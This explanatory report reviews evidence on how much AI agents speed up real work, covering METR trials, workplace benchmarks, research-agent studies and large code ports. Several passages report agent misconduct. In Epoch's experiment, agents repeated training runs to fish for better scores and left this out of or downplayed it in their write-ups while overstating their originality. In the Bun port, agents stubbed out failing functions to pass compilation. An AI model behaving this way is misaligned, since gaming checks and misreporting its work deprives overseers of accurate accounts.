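| Returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates are speedups, and both intervals include zero. METR calls the first "a speedup of -18%", which readers could mistake for a slowdown.

The new developers' repositories were more varied and included smaller, younger and less mature projects. If AI helps more when there is less to know about a project, this group should have gained more. It seems to have gained less, but the intervals imply the difference between the groups is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

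METR doesn't trust these numbers much, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

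If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial underestimates the time AI saves. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 50, so the total falls from 1,000 minutes to 770, a change of −23%. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers measure a change of −5% on the remaining six.

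The coin flip can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks she submits. The estimate can even have the wrong sign. If AI had slowed the six ordinary tasks to 105 minutes each, the true change over all ten would be −17%, but the trial's estimate would be +5%.

How far this moved METR's result depends on how much work was left out and how much time AI would have saved on it. If the missing tasks made up a fifth of the new developers' work, measured by time without AI, and AI would have halved the time they took, the −4% would become −13%. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If all the missing tasks were like that, the figure would be −21%. METR thinks the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the most enthusiastic AI users are probably missing.

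Some of the bias arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were mostly long ones, the finished ones would make work without AI look too fast and the benefit of AI too small.

The time spent on a task became hard to record. A developer might spend 20 minutes writing prompts and checking the result, and work on something unrelated for the 40 minutes that the agent runs. She could report 20 minutes or 60. If the task would take an hour by hand, the first answer gives a 67% reduction in time and the second gives no change. Developers who run several agents at once have to make this choice throughout the day.

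### Which tasks and developers gained

A reanalysis of METR's released data looked for differences hidden by the averages. It estimated an overall change of −6%, with −12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and −5% for the others.

That fits the first trial, where developers also had some idea of which issues suited AI. But the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, preferring a cutoff that gave a larger difference. A task must also be fairly long to save an hour, so the −12% partly describes long tasks. The reanalysis gives no measure of uncertainty for either figure.

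It also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls individual estimates towards the overall average. This is sensible when some developers have done only a few tasks, and it makes extreme estimates rarer. The largest gain was −25%.

The same reanalysis includes a guess at the effect of selection, which comes to −20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favorable ones in the data. I'd treat this as an illustration, because the data can't show how AI would have done on work that nobody submitted, and the developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks expected a change of −90%.

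### One task, two models

In February, METR listed alternatives that included shorter and more intensive experiments, randomizing by developer, and returning to fixed tasks. Fixed tasks prevent people from holding tasks back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that also avoids asking anyone to work without AI.

All participants had to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR calls this a 1.8x speedup, which this report expresses as a −45% change in time.

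The figure compares two models, so it isn't comparable to the −4% or the −18%, which compare AI with no AI. The task also suits agents, because they can easily check each attempt by timing it. The newer model might save much less time on a job where the hard part is finding out what a maintainer would accept.

### Tools, habits and context

The returning developers are the best evidence that something changed during 2025. In the first trial, the 16 developers overall took 19% longer with AI. The ten who came back later took 18% less time with it. Going by the published intervals, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be fairly unlikely if nothing had changed. However, the ten chose to return, and AI may not have slowed them down by 19% in the first trial.

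Lower context demands probably don't explain that change, since the developers were experienced contributors working on their own projects both times. Better tools and better habits are both plausible explanations, but the trial can't separate their effects because the developers got newer models and more practice over the same months. The November pilot does isolate the effect of the model, since participants otherwise differed only by chance. It shows that newer models can save people a lot of time on at least one well-specified task, but it doesn't show how much of the returning developers' improvement came from the models.

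Habits also affect which tasks people do. Some developers told METR that with agents they took on different work, suited to what AI does well. In a May note on this kind of substitution, METR (2026) discusses an estimate that people use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. If people kept doing tasks in the same proportions, they would get about 10% more done. The estimate is higher, at around 17%, because it assumes that people shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up. METR suspects that 17% is too high for another reason, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. A trial that fixes the tasks in advance does not measure this shift.

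Context is the hardest of the three to isolate, because it varied along with nearly everything else. A direct test would give the same tasks to insiders and outsiders, with and without AI, and compare how much each group gained. If developers varied as much as they did in METR's second trial, and each did about 14 tasks, a trial split evenly between the groups would need roughly 180 developers for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in the effect of AI. That is three times as many as METR had, and they would have to do half their work without AI. Replacing the no-AI condition with an older model would make recruitment easier, but the trial would then show only whether insiders and outsiders benefit equally from the upgrade to a newer model.

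## Simulated workplaces and complete commissioned projects

To test what an agent can do alone, some researchers have built simulated offices where it has to search shared files and message colleagues. Others have given agents whole projects that somebody once paid a person to do. A study that recruited 180 developers would be expensive, and it would only measure how much AI helps people who are doing the work themselves.

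Agents have done badly on many of these tests. Missing context may be one reason, but the tasks are also longer than most benchmark tasks and often involve awkward software or unusual file formats. Because these difficulties are mixed together, the causes of failure are more informative here than the failure rate.

### A company with simulated staff

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark set in an imaginary software start-up. The agent gets its own computer and four internal websites, for code, documents, task tracking and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulates the other employees, each with a name, a job and a list of projects. The 175 tasks include programming, project management, personnel work and finance.

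In one finance task, the agent has to complete part of Form 6765, which American companies use to claim a tax credit for research. The instructions point to the accounts, the wage figures and the official guidance. Those files leave two of the 16 questions ambiguous, so the agent has to message the finance director, David Wong, about them. Correct answers to all 16 questions earn five points, and contacting Wong earns three.

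An agent's score on a task is half the share of points it earns, plus another 50% if it earns them all. An agent that guessed both ambiguous answers correctly and never wrote to Wong would get

0.5 × 5/8 = 31%

This gives the agent something most benchmarks leave out, a colleague who knows things that aren't in the files. But the instructions name Wong and tell the agent to ask him about anything ambiguous. A new accountant at a real company might have to notice the ambiguity first, then find out who could resolve it. Agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about rules they had no reason to suspect, so the tax form would probably be much harder without that instruction.

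Some agents failed even when a colleague had given them the information they needed. In one task, an agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished. Another agent did lack something, because it couldn't find the right person in the chat system, but it responded strangely by giving a different user that person's name.

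Simulated colleagues can also give false information, as the conversation with Alex shows. Alex says that Chen Xinyi is on the frontend team, but the company's staff list makes her the human resources manager. This didn't cause the agent's failure, though a similar mistake about a tax form might cause one. Xu and colleagues think such errors are rare. When they checked the 41 tasks with simulated colleagues in an early version, they found a problem in only one run.

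In the revised paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. GPT-4o completed 8.6% in one harness and 4.0% in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old, so its score is mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of failures is more useful. Most models struggled with tasks that used the chat system, which Xu and colleagues blame on poor communication skills. Most also struggled with the document site, where a welcome message covered the page and one type of agent couldn't find the button to close it, a step that required no knowledge of the company.

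Models did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, although Xu and colleagues think people would find the office tasks easier. They suggest that models have seen a lot of public code but few of the private records that administrators work with. If so, the models lack general experience with office work, which an administrator from any other company would have. No human professionals attempted the tasks, so it isn't clear how many a newcomer would have finished.

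The agent also has no history with the simulated company. The websites can be reset to the same starting state for every run, and no colleague complains later about what the agent did. Xu and colleagues mostly chose tasks with well-defined goals, which they meant to be clear enough that a person wouldn't need to go back to whoever assigned them.

### Files from banks, law firms and consultancies

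*APEX-Agents* (2026) covers professional work in more depth, though without simulated colleagues. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which are set in 33 "worlds", or simulated projects, each with its own files and software. The tasks include reviewing contracts, valuing businesses in spreadsheets and reconciling survey results, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026).

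In January 2026, the best scores on a single attempt were 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting. These scores came from GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so they are also out of date.

*APEX-Harm* (2026) explains that each world is designed to contain the information its tasks require, including the project's background and constraints. An agent may overlook a relevant memo or fail to see that it applies, but it never needs a fact that only a partner knows.

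*APEX-Harm* simulates more of an office. Its tasks come with 115 to 328 shared files, along with email, calendars and chat among partners, associates and analysts. It tests whether agents do harm in this setting, for example by following malicious instructions hidden in a file. It doesn't test whether a longer record of the project helps agents do better work.

Strict grading can give an agent a low pass rate even when its work is mostly right. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, an agent passes an APEX task only if it meets every criterion. If a task had five independent criteria, an agent that met each one 77% of the time would pass only 27% of the time.

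Sometimes the result depends on a single unwritten convention. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 516 customer and employee support tasks in which a simulated user holds private information that the agent has to obtain. A program then compares the final records with a reference version, so an agent that makes the correct decision but records it with nonstandard values fails. If earlier records show which values the company uses, the convention is discoverable context. If they don't, the agent is in the same position as the programmers whose function had to be called get_annotation.

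Researchers can test AI on tasks from their own workplace instead of simulating one. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe tests based on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Agents have to gather the context themselves, and Epoch judges their work by the standards it expects humans to meet. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, had earlier tried to automate his own job, but AI failed all of his tasks. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on Epoch's rubric.

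That is substantial progress, although a rubric score isn't the same as a pass, and the newer models that Hong tested still fell short of the employee standard. Epoch's test is the closest of the office tests here to an ordinary assignment, because the people who set the work also know what they would accept from a colleague. But graphic design requires visual judgment as well as familiarity with the house style, so a low mark could reflect a lack of either.

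### Projects that somebody paid for

A client can't assume that a freelancer knows how the company works, so the brief has to explain most of what matters. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, mostly through the website Upwork. The projects include video games, architectural drawings, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and some took more than 100.

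The agent gets the brief and the client's files. Three people compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost all the work fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the agents' work improves.

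In the first results, from October 2025, an agent called Manus did best, producing acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The freelancers had charged $1,720 in total for those projects, only 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so Manus succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it had to operate a computer through its screen. These agents are all more than a year old, so their scores are not a good measure of what current agents can do.

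Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the evaluators' comments from roughly 400 evaluations. A piece of work could have several problems at once.

| Problem | Share of the agents' work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

None of these categories is for failures caused by missing information. "Poor quality" may include a few cases where the agent didn't know what the client liked, but the examples mostly involve instructions or materials that the agent had. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the supplied sketches, or produced several views of a house that looked different from one view to the next.

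Mazeika and colleagues also removed most of the ways missing context could cause trouble. The person who did each project supplied the brief, and the researchers went back to that person if anything was missing. They excluded projects that required talking with a client or working in a team.

A comparison with GDPval supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the experts on GDPval at around the same time. Both benchmarks supply the context, so missing context can't explain most of the gap of about 45 percentage points between them. The kind of work probably explains more. GDPval tasks mainly require documents and spreadsheets, while many freelance projects involve video, 3D models or interactive graphics. The few freelance projects that agents completed well included report writing, simple data visualisations, logos and sound editing.

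Mazeika and colleagues suggest that agents often couldn't check work when checking meant watching, listening to or playing it. This resembles the explanation based on easy checks, except that a human freelancer can check a video just by watching it.

The index is therefore weak evidence of how well agents would handle an employee's assignments. An employee can act on "Update the slides for Thursday" if they know which slides are meant, what happens on Thursday and what the director disliked last time. A freelancer would need most of that in writing, and an agent that could complete every project in the index might still not know where to start without it.

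### Research graded by the people who had already done it

Open-ended research has no client's brief, and nobody can specify in advance exactly what a good answer would be. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on it with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a major conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

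One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a type of model that makes predictions from tables had changed in character. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, rented processors for its experiments and web access. The authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about which approaches might work.

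The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced typeset papers. The researchers had to fix only one technical fault, in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the experiments were poorly chosen and the writing was hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

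Lack of information explains surprisingly little of this. The authors considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never seriously changed direction in the more than 100 hours remaining.

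Each agent could also send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made, including that the personality traits in the first study looked hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had rated their early drafts favorably.

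The agents did not run out of resources either. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which the agents knew about from the start.

Part of what the agents lacked was the knowledge to tell which of 20 criticisms would sink a paper. An experienced researcher can do this, but the AI reviews mixed fatal criticisms with minor complaints. Researchers across the field have this knowledge, so it isn't context in the narrow sense. Kirgis and colleagues call it judgment, though some of them prefer other explanations, such as an agent getting locked into its first conclusion.

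The original authors had some context that the agents lacked, since they had spent months learning what didn't work. A doctoral student with the same question would have had a supervisor, who might have said on the second day that the data were too thin, but the agents had no such person to ask. The study had no comparison group of human researchers who were new to the question and had only six days, so it can't show how much of the gap the missing context explains.

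Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews so that others could check their reading of the results. They also repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and it mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in a little over two days.

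### Telling the agent the answer

If agents fail at research because they lack a crucial piece of information, supplying it should help a lot. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that partly tests this. Agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

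Sol's method achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for that. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, and Epoch also reran Fable 5 with the paper's text.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's improvement |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
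| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorised | Highest score of the agents, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorised | Tried SDPO, then dropped it after several bad results |
| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Below SDPO's score |

Knowing about the method seems to have helped Astra, which built its solution on a partial version of SDPO. Astra is also a stronger model than Sol, so the table can't show how much of its lead came from that knowledge. But none of the models matched the original result, even with the main idea available. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea, as well as having one, is still a bottleneck.

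That seems right, with one reservation. A paper rarely contains everything its authors learned while making a method work, such as which settings were fragile or how long to continue a disappointing run. Fable 5.1 stopped after several negative experiments. Someone from the original team might have recognised those results as a normal stage, much as group A in Naur's story saw at once what group B had missed in the documents.

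Fable 5's failures are harder to interpret because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's experiment, Fable 5's scores understate what the underlying model could do.

The agents in the two studies also reported their failures differently. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. In Epoch's experiment, where the agents were trying to improve a score, both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better one. Fable 5 called this fishing in its working notes, but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

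In both write-ups, the models also overstated how original their methods were, even though their reasoning showed which earlier work they had borrowed from. Epoch's staff noticed because they checked the results and knew the earlier methods. A manager who didn't know those methods could easily have accepted either report, so someone with inside knowledge may still need to review an agent's work on a project.

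## Usage records, surveys and case reports

People who know a project review agents' work every day in public repositories, which record their decisions. Surveys record what users think agents have done for them, and engineers have published accounts of some very large jobs. All three sources cover real work, but people chose which jobs to give an agent, and those may be quite unlike the ones they kept for themselves.

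### What maintainers merge

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a sample of human pull requests. Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% went in without further changes, which is about 46% of all those submitted. The other merged ones often needed bug fixes, better documentation or changes to meet the project's standards.

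The 83.8% merge rate looks much better than the result of METR's blind review, in which maintainers would have turned down nearly half of the patches that passed the tests. But the agents in that study worked alone and had one attempt. A developer using Claude Code can correct the agent, tell it what it doesn't know, and throw away a bad patch before any maintainer sees it. Public records don't include these discarded attempts. If developers threw away one attempt in three, a merge rate of 83.8% would mean that only 56% of attempts succeeded.

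Developers also tend to hand over work that suits an agent. In this sample they relied on Claude Code for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), documentation and tests. Suppose an agent's patches would be good enough to merge for 90% of a project's 40 routine jobs, but for only 30% of the 60 jobs that depend on the project's history. If the developers delegate all the routine jobs and five of the others, the recorded merge rate would be 83%, compared with 54% if they delegated all 100.

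*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared merge rates for different types of change across about 33,000 pull requests from five agents. The rates were highest for documentation and changes to the build or automatic testing, and lowest for bug fixes and performance improvements. Agents may do worse when a change depends on what the program is supposed to do, but documentation may also be easier to write, and reviewers may read it less strictly.

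Their close reading of 600 pull requests is more informative about context. Some of the rejected ones duplicated another pull request or added a feature the project didn't want. Their code may have been fine, and the reason for rejecting them lay outside the code, as it would if an agent repaired the module that the sympy maintainer's colleague was about to replace. Other pull requests never got a reviewer's real attention, so a pull request that wasn't merged wasn't always bad work.

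A merged pull request isn't always good. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,000 agent pull requests and found that projects accepted them less often than human ones, although the changes were structurally simpler. A collection that large includes many small personal projects, where the person who ran the agent may also merge its work.

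### Context as a cost to firms

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has looked at whether firms can supply the context that harder tasks need. The September 2025 report examined requests that businesses sent through Anthropic's API, which lets a company's software call the model. In 77% of the sampled requests, the business delegated the task instead of working through it with Claude, compared with about half of the conversations in Anthropic's app.

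Tasks with longer inputs had longer outputs, but the increase was less than proportional. A 1% longer input was associated with a 0.38% longer output, so doubling the input was associated with about 30% more output. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks need a lot of well-chosen context, and that some firms may have to modernise their data and reorganise how they work to provide it. If so, the cost of gathering information could limit use even where the model is good enough.

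The suggestion is plausible, but length is a crude measure of context, since a long input may just be a long document to summarise. The records also leave out the most relevant cases, because a firm that can't assemble the information for a task probably never sends the request.

### Faster work and more valuable work

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It had four main questions, one about speed and three about value. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, their team would need to replace them.

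| Self-reported effect of AI | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed, around March 2026 | 3x |
| Value, around March 2026 (three questions) | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value in March 2025, looking back | 1.3x |
| Value in March 2027, forecast | 2.5x |

Working three times as fast cuts completion time by 67%. The gain in value is smaller, probably because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI didn't affect the other 36 hours, the same tasks would have taken 156 hours without it, a speedup of 3.9x. But if the website is worth only as much to the academic as six hours of ordinary work, the value of the week has risen by 5%.

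Value can also rise by more than speed if AI enables an important project that nobody could have attempted without it. Value is more useful to an employer than speed, but harder to estimate. METR designed two of the value questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but they didn't.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. People who used AI more reported larger gains, as did people at startups. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, possibly because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speedup. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. Two of the seven had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

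The survey's median answer for March 2025 was a gain of 1.3x, about what the developers in that trial believed they were getting while AI slowed them down. The survey reached different people and asked about value, so the similarity doesn't prove that its respondents were also wrong.

METR's survey collected examples of work for which people do and don't use AI. Its main questions weren't about context, but an analysis of those examples might show how often people don't use AI because of missing information.

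Companies' internal measures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note by METR (2026) suggests some reasons. AI code might be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and some of it might be low-stakes code worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If eight times the code is really four times as much after allowing for length, and five eighths of that is worth a tenth of the usual amount, the total is worth 1.75 times what the engineer produced before.

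Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about their productivity. METR (2026) thought the survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Staff later estimated the productivity gain from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 4x. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, one straightforward reading of that figure is that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

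### Half a million lines in 11 days

An advantage of case reports is that outsiders can often inspect the product. Bun, for example, is an open-source program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in a language called Zig. Zig programmers must decide when to free each piece of memory, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, catches most such mistakes before the program runs.

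Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in how the result looks. But Claude Code has run on the port since June, so it is more than a demonstration.

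Up to 64 copies of Claude shared the three years of work, each doing small pieces in parallel. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the copies worked through before turning to the failing tests.

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they check what Bun does regardless of the language Bun itself is written in. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

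The arrangement resembles MirrorCode, except that the agents could also read the original code. The old program, the tests and Sumner settled nearly everything an outsider would have had to ask about.

| What the agents needed to know | Where they got it |
|---|---|
| What the program should do | The Zig code and the test suite |
| How to express each Zig pattern in Rust | A guide that Claude wrote after about three hours of discussion with Sumner |
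| When each piece of memory could be freed | Other agents' analysis of the code, which Sumner read over |
| Whether to rewrite, how far to redesign, and when to merge | Sumner |

The port was an enormous job, but an agent doing it would have lacked very little context. An agent could have worked on it for a day without knowing what Bun's users had complained about that month or what the team planned to build next.

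The project still needed supervision from somebody who knew what the instructions meant. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile. They stopped doing this a few hours after he changed the reviewers' instructions. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which is a reason not to expect the same results from a one-line prompt.

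### Decisions that only the code recorded

One part of the port did depend on decisions that nobody had written down. Rust requires code to make clear how long each piece of memory has to last, and the Zig code didn't state this. Bun's developers had relied on a few conventions and what Sumner calls "really close attention". Agents went through the fields of every data structure, traced how the program used them, and proposed a lifetime for each of the difficult ones. Two more agents then tried to find fault with each proposal.

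This worked because the old program could run properly only if it mostly respected those lifetimes, so there was evidence of the decisions throughout the code. The agents could discover this context, although it took a lot of reading. They also didn't need to know why anybody had made a decision, which, judging by the Microsoft bug histories, is the hardest thing to recover from records.

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and then broke. In one case, the old program had ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, and the new one crashed on it. The old behavior may have been deliberate or accidental, but users could depend on it either way. In another case, an agent used a placeholder of 64 where the old code allowed 2,048 or more. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and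 real projects exceeded the new limit.

The test suite caught neither fault. The second was careless, since the right number was in the old code and the agent had left a comment about replacing the placeholder. Nineteen regressions are few for a program of this size, but others may have gone unnoticed.

Sumner chose a literal translation partly so that the team could maintain the result. The Rust code has the same structure as the Zig code and nearly the same names, so anyone who understood the old version can navigate the new one. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program. A complete redesign might have produced better Rust that nobody at Bun understood, and it would have left many more decisions to the agents.

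### GitHub's slower route

GitHub took a more cautious approach when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the new version has 800,000 lines of production Rust and says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks, roughly nine times as long as Bun's port.

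GitHub replaced the program in stages through 128 pull requests, using an interface that let the old and new code work together. It released new versions throughout, so real use could expose faults that the tests had missed. People also reviewed the changes, but the 800,000 lines averaged more than 6,000 per pull request, so probably no one read all of them closely.

Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 in model use. Those figures omit the human reviewers and what GitHub had already spent working out what the software should do. A team building something new would have to pay for that work.

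*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists both projects alongside recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting. It quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who warned in 2000 that rewriting from scratch is the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. One of his reasons was that a team that starts again loses context, because the ugly parts of old code are often fixes for problems that took years of use to discover. A literal translation keeps most of those fixes, so Spolsky's warning applies less to Bun than to a new design.

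The list can't show how often such projects succeed, because companies seldom publish accounts of rewrites they abandoned.

Some ports follow a looser specification, such as scores on public benchmarks. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a language model translate OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used benchmark scores to guide improvements. A port developed this way could lose a feature that a few users need without any drop in its scores.

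Older systems may be harder still. A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. Bun's port was faster, at nearly 1.5 million lines a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in a matter of months, and worries that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. Bun's port doesn't refute this, because it had a huge test suite and Bun's original author on hand, while a thirty-year-old payments system may have few useful tests and nobody left who can explain its rounding rules.

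### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic, one of the places where agents do the most work, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

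The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. METR is more guarded, and writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

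The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, expresses the same reservation about more complex work. If progress on benchmarks carries over, agents should get better at finding context, but that wouldn't help with decisions nobody recorded.

Anthropic's own research is an example of how much the slower parts of a job matter. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Even if that were accurate, it would be compatible with a much smaller overall gain. If 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the overall speedup would be

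1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2 times. The 55% is only the share that makes the two figures agree, and progress in AI also depends on computing power and on which experiments people choose. But in any job where an agent speeds up the coding and a person still has to find out what colleagues want, finding that out soon takes up most of the time.

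Supplying context might not be enough either. Newsroom America reports that in METR's capability tests later in November, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging an argument requires hardly any knowledge of a particular workplace, so this weakness probably comes more from poor judgment than from missing context.
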